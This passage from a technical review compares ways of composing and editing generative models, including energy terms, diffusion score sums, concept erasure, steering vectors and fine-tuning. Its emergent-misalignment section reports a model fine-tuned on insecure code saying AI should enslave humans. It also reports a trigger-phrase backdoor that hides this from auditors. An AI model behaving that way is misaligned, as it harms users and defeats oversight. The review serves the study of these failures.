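The edits worked, but less cleanly than in the four-picture example. Adding the colour requirement reduced accuracy on position by 18 percentage points. Negation only reduced how often the unwanted colour appeared from about 20% to about 10%, perhaps because the researchers used a very small α of 0.01. When they subtracted four colours at once, 98.2% of the objects had the fifth colour. When the request was for either of two positions, the object appeared in the first 43% of the time and in the second 41%, so about 15% of the pictures satisfied neither.

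In another experiment, they trained a position model, froze it, trained a shape model to work with it, and then added a colour model in the same way. Adding the two models lowered accuracy on position from 90% to 78%. When they trained a generative adversarial network (GAN), an older kind of image generator, on the same three datasets in turn, its accuracy on position fell from 94% to 12%. The GAN was much more accurate on colour, at 98% against 52% for the EBMs. Freezing the earlier networks probably explains much of why the EBMs lost less accuracy on position. Freezing is convenient with EBMs because their energies can be added together, so a frozen network still contributes to the total.

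### Why diffusion scores do not simply add

*Compositional Visual Generation with Composable Diffusion Models* (2022) combined diffusion models by adding their scores at every denoising step. A score is the slope of a log-probability, and the slope of a sum is the sum of the slopes, so this method is correct for clean data. It is generally wrong at the noise levels between clean data and pure noise.

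Suppose two models have each learned a standard normal distribution. Multiplying the two densities gives a normal distribution with variance ½. If we add noise of variance 1 to that product, its variance becomes 1.5, and the score at x = 1 is −1/1.5 ≈ −0.67. If we add the noise to each model first, each has variance 2, and the two scores at x = 1 add up to −1.

| Noise variance | Correct score of the combination at x = 1 | Sum of the two scores |
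|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.00 | −2.00 |
| 1 | −0.67 | −1.00 |
| 3 | −0.29 | −0.50 |

Multiplying and then blurring gives a different result from blurring and then multiplying, as *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?* (2026) also points out. *CFGComposer* (2026) derives the missing term and shows that leaving it out amounts to assuming that the conditions are independent given the noisy image. This assumption fails because a hint of sunshine in a blurred photograph makes a beach more likely, whereas a sharp photograph shows directly whether each is present.

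Du, Durkan and colleagues (2023), in *Reduce, Reuse, Recycle*, corrected the samples by changing the sampler. The summed scores describe a sequence of distributions that ends at the right one, but ordinary denoising steps don't follow that sequence. The researchers therefore ran extra sampling steps at each noise level so that the samples could settle before moving to the next. If the network returns an energy, the sampler can also compare energies before and after each proposed step and reject some steps, which removes the error from using steps of finite size.

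They tested this on a model that had learned to place only one object at a time, asking it for several objects at chosen places in one picture. With five objects, the share of pictures with every object in the right place was as follows:

| Network returns | Ordinary denoising | Extra steps | Extra steps with rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| A score | 57.4% | 62.3% | Not possible |
| An energy | 51.0% | 68.1% | 72.7% |

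This is one of the clearer benefits of an explicit energy, but it appears only with the better sampler. The energy network did worse under ordinary denoising. The extra sampling can take five times as long, and the energy network needs twice the memory and computation of a score network.

*Feynman-Kac Correctors in Diffusion* (Skreta, Akhound-Sadegh et al., 2025) presents a correction that doesn't need an energy function. The method generates many samples in parallel, keeps a running weight for each that corrects for the error introduced by summing the scores, and replaces low-weight samples with copies of high-weight ones.

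In *Catastrophic Compositional Generation* (2026), Soiffer, Squires and colleagues show when this correction fails. They measured the distance between the generated samples and the correct combination (0 is ideal). In one test, where the combination lay within the training data of its parts, the correction cut the distance from 1.17 to 0.14. In another, where the combination lay mostly outside that data, the correction cut the distance from 0.64 to 0.08 with exact scores but raised it from 0.85 to 2.83 with learned ones. The researchers also trained a model on pictures that mostly showed empty rooms or rooms with a single object. In the samples they present, a couch and a coffee table never appeared together, with or without the correction. A developer who adds a rule for unusual situations would face the same problem, because the learned scores can be wrong even when the formula is right.

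Wang and Du combine Equilibrium Matching models by adding their outputs. Each model has only one landscape, so this avoids the mismatch between noise levels. But the outputs aren't slopes of log-probability, so adding them doesn't multiply the models' probabilities.

Language models have a similar problem. In *DExperts* (2021), Liu, Sap and colleagues steer a language model by adding the logits of a model trained on desirable text and subtracting those of one trained on undesirable text. This combines next-token preferences, which isn't the same as combining preferences over whole texts. Suppose two models each start with *a* or *b* equally often. After *a*, the first model continues with *a* 90% of the time, and the second continues with *b* 90% of the time. After *b*, both choose evenly. Adding their logits token by token gives a combination that starts with *a* 50% of the time. Multiplying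 their probabilities for whole texts lowers this to 26%, because the two models favor different continuations of *a*.

### Erasing something a diffusion model has learned

A NOT term works only while somebody runs it, and anyone who has the weights can leave it out. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, therefore trained the subtraction into the weights of Stable Diffusion. Their target distribution is

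p_new(x) ∝ p_old(x) / p_old(c | x)^η

where p_old(c | x) is the probability that image x shows the concept c, and η sets the strength of the erasure. A frozen copy of the model predicts the noise in a half-finished picture twice, once with the concept's name as the prompt and once without. The difference between the predictions represents the concept. The researchers then fine-tune the model so that, when given that name, it predicts

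ε_new(x_t, c) = ε_old(x_t) − η·(ε_old(x_t, c) − ε_old(x_t))

The method needs only the concept's name and no new pictures.

The formula implies some damage to similar concepts. Suppose the concept is "church", and the original model assigns a probability of 0.9 that a church picture shows a church, 0.1 that a castle picture does, and 0.01 that a beach picture does. With η = 1, the church picture becomes 90 times less probable relative to the beach picture, and the castle picture 10 times less. With η = 3, the castle picture becomes 1,000 times less probable relative to the beach picture.

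Gandikota and colleagues erased ten kinds of object, one at a time. On average, a classifier recognised the erased object in 78.2% of pictures before the edit and 12.6% after it. Recognition of the other nine objects also fell, from 78.2% to 63.2%. Erasing French horns cut their recognition from 99.6% to 0.4%, but it also cut recognition of the other objects from 75.8% to 49.4%. After churches were erased, the classifier still recognised them in 54.2% of pictures, partly because the edit sometimes removed only details such as crosses.

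With η = 1, erasure removed 83% of cases of explicit imagery and lowered recognition of ordinary objects by 7%. Raising η to 10 removed 92% of cases but lowered recognition by 34%.

The effect also depended on which weights were changed. Changing only the layers that read the prompt removed an artist's style when the prompt named the artist, while changing other styles little. Changing the remaining layers also removed elements of Van Gogh's style from pictures in other artists' styles.

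Amara, Humayun and colleagues (2025), in *Erasing More Than Intended?*, measured how much erasing one concept damages related ones. If a developer erases "cat", the model should also stop drawing kittens but still draw tigers. This table shows how often a classifier recognised each kind of object, averaged over ten erased concepts. ESD is Gandikota and colleagues' method. UCE, from *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (2023), calculates the weight change directly instead of training, and Receler trains with adversarial prompts.

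| Method | Erased object | Its synonyms | Visually similar objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 86.5% | 90.2% | 85.0% |
| UCE | 41.8% | 68.3% | 82.7% |
| ESD | 24.5% | 50.5% | 65.9% |
| Receler | 8.1% | 20.0% | 65.4% |

UCE left similar objects almost untouched but often failed to erase the target. Receler erased the target far more thoroughly than ESD and did the same damage to similar objects, so better methods can improve on this trade-off. Artistic styles were harder to separate. After Receler erased one artist, recognition of similar artists fell from 69.0% to 22.8%.

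Damage can also accumulate as more concepts are erased. *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* reports that pictures began to lose artistic nuance after 1,000 erasures. *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025) tries to limit side effects by searching for the best replacement among the concepts closest to the erased one.

### Whether the concept is gone

A model that no longer draws churches when asked may have lost the concept or may only have learned to avoid it. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues tested seven erasure methods in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (2025). All seven looked successful with ordinary prompts, where a classifier found the erased concept in at most 4.4% of pictures. More thorough tests recovered erased concepts from several of the models, and some methods that passed one kind of test failed another.

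The methods that left the fewest traces tended to do the most damage to unrelated concepts. Models edited with the two most thorough methods drew recognisable versions of those concepts only 52–53% of the time, compared with 75% for UCE, which left many traces. *Zero-Residual Concept Erasure via Progressive Alignment in Text-to-Image Model* (2025) reports that after a newer method was applied, a classifier never recognised the target concept, and other concepts survived better than with the methods it was compared against. That is a good result on the model's outputs, but Lu and colleagues' work shows that such tests can miss what remains inside the model.

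Later training can also undo an edit. *Erased but Recoverable* (2026) finds that erasure can be fragile when a model is fine-tuned for another purpose, and argues that researchers have paid too little attention to this problem. Gandikota and colleagues described their edit as permanent and hard to circumvent even for users with the weights, which now looks too optimistic.

Autoregressive image generators have these problems too. *Obliviate* (2026) erases concepts from them, also by training against a negative-guidance target. Stronger guidance again erased more but eventually worsened the images, though the strength at which this happened varied by model. This suggests that much of the side effect comes from removing one concept from a network that uses the same weights for many concepts.

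### Steering and fine-tuning language models

Developers can steer a language model at run time by adding a vector to its internal activity. In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Chen, Arditi and colleagues construct such vectors for traits including malice, flattery and making up facts. The model answers the same questions under instructions that encourage the trait and instructions that discourage it. The difference between the average activity in the two cases is the persona vector v, and steering replaces the activity h at one layer with

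h + α·v

A positive α strengthens the trait and a negative one weakens it. In two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, the vectors changed the traits in the expected direction. They also helped predict side effects of training. How far fine-tuning moved a model along a vector correlated at 0.76 to 0.97 with how strongly the model then showed the trait.

Subtracting an unwanted trait's vector from a fine-tuned model reduced the trait but also lowered scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Chen, Arditi and colleagues limited the trait while preserving more general knowledge by adding the vector during fine-tuning and removing it afterwards. Because the vector already supplied the trait, fine-tuning didn't need to build as much of it into the weights.

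A steering vector is as easy to add and remove as an energy term, but its effect on the odds between two answers is harder to calculate because it depends on what all the later layers do with the vector. *AxBench* (2025) compared steering methods on two of Google's Gemma models and found that writing an instruction in the prompt worked better than any of them.

Fine-tuning on human preferences makes larger and longer-lasting changes. In OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), people preferred the answers of a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model to those of the original GPT-3 about 85% of the time. The fine-tuning also lowered scores on some reading and translation tests, but OpenAI reduced this drop by mixing in pretraining text. When such training includes a KL penalty for diverging from the original model, its optimum is equivalent to adding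 one reward term to the original model's energy.

### A narrow edit with broad effects

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow task can change its behavior on unrelated ones. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant writes code with security holes and doesn't tell the user. They then asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to code. On eight selected questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans, while the original GPT-4o gave none.

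The insecure code alone doesn't explain the broad change, since training on the same kind of code didn't produce it when the user in the examples asked for the code for a security class. The original examples fit both a narrow preference for insecure code and a broader one for harming users, just as the red doors in the maze fit two goals. Training on them evidently strengthened something closer to the broader preference.

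The change can also stay hidden. The researchers trained another version to write insecure code only when a trigger phrase appeared in the prompt. Without the phrase, fewer than one answer in 1,000 was misaligned, so an auditor who didn't know the phrase would probably have cleared the model.

OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) traced much of emergent misalignment to a few features found with a sparse autoencoder (SAE). The most important feature was active for morally questionable characters in the training text. Fine-tuning an affected model on a few hundred harmless examples largely restored its normal behaviour. In this case, the SAE revealed a cause that was hard to guess from the training data, even though the model had no explicit energy function.

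Erasure studies on image models could miss this kind of change because they mostly test whether a model can still draw other things on request. To find a broader shift in preferences, researchers would also have to use prompts that leave the content open and compare what the model draws before and after the edit.

### Locating a fact and editing it

Finding where a network stores a preference might show researchers where to edit it. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this idea for facts. Earlier researchers had used causal tracing to find where a language model stores a fact, for example that the Space Needle is in Seattle. They scrambled the model's representation of the words "Space Needle", then restored the original activity at one layer at a time to see which layer brought back the right answer.

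Hase and colleagues edited facts at different layers of GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, and checked whether the edits succeeded more often where tracing had located the fact. They found almost no relationship. Some layers were better places to edit, whichever fact was involved. For one standard editing method, the choice of layer alone explained about 95% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results barely improved the prediction.

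Causal tracing shows which activity in a model carries a fact to the answer. Other layers can override that activity, so the best place to change the answer may be in another part of the model.

Later work found that a different kind of localisation can improve editing. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024) distinguished the components that look up facts about a subject from those that pass the result on to the output. Edits to the lookup components held up better when the researchers rephrased the question or tried to retrain the old fact. But a successful edit doesn't prove that the location was right. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) found that well-chosen edits at random places in a network could change its truthfulness as much as edits at places chosen using probes.

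This problem hardly arises in a small Boltzmann machine, because the model stores the direct interaction between two visible units in their coupling, and a developer would change it there. A deep energy network has no such parameter for each preference, and none of the composition experiments described above tried to find and change a preference inside the network.

### Precision, side effects and permanence

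No study has made the same edit to matched models from all these families, so the side effects in this table come from different tasks and aren't directly comparable.

| Edit | What developers can calculate beforehand | A measured side effect | What can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding an energy term | The change in odds between any two outputs | Accuracy on position fell from 98% to 80% | Running the model without the term |
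| Erasing a concept from a diffusion model | The intended target, but not the trained result | Recognition of similar objects fell from 85% to 66% with ESD | Later fine-tuning, in some cases |
| Adding a steering vector | The change in activity at one layer | Lower scores on general knowledge | Running the model without the vector |
| Fine-tuning a language model | The KL optimum, if the reward is known | Misaligned answers rose from 0% to 20% after training on insecure code | More fine-tuning |

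Energy terms are in theory the most precise of these edits, because the arithmetic applies to every pair of outputs. They are this precise only if the term correctly detects what it is meant to change and the sampler follows the combined energy. Developers can apply the same arithmetic to a language model's finished texts by generating many answers, adding a penalty to each one's negative log-probability and resampling. This takes a lot of computation when acceptable answers are rare, and an energy's gradient may then help the sampler find them.

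Edits that are easy to remove suit a developer who controls the running system and wants to correct mistakes quickly, but they offer little protection once other people have the weights. Editing the weights offers more protection, though later fine-tuning can reduce it, in language models too. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) found in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* that even fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data could weaken a model's earlier safety training.
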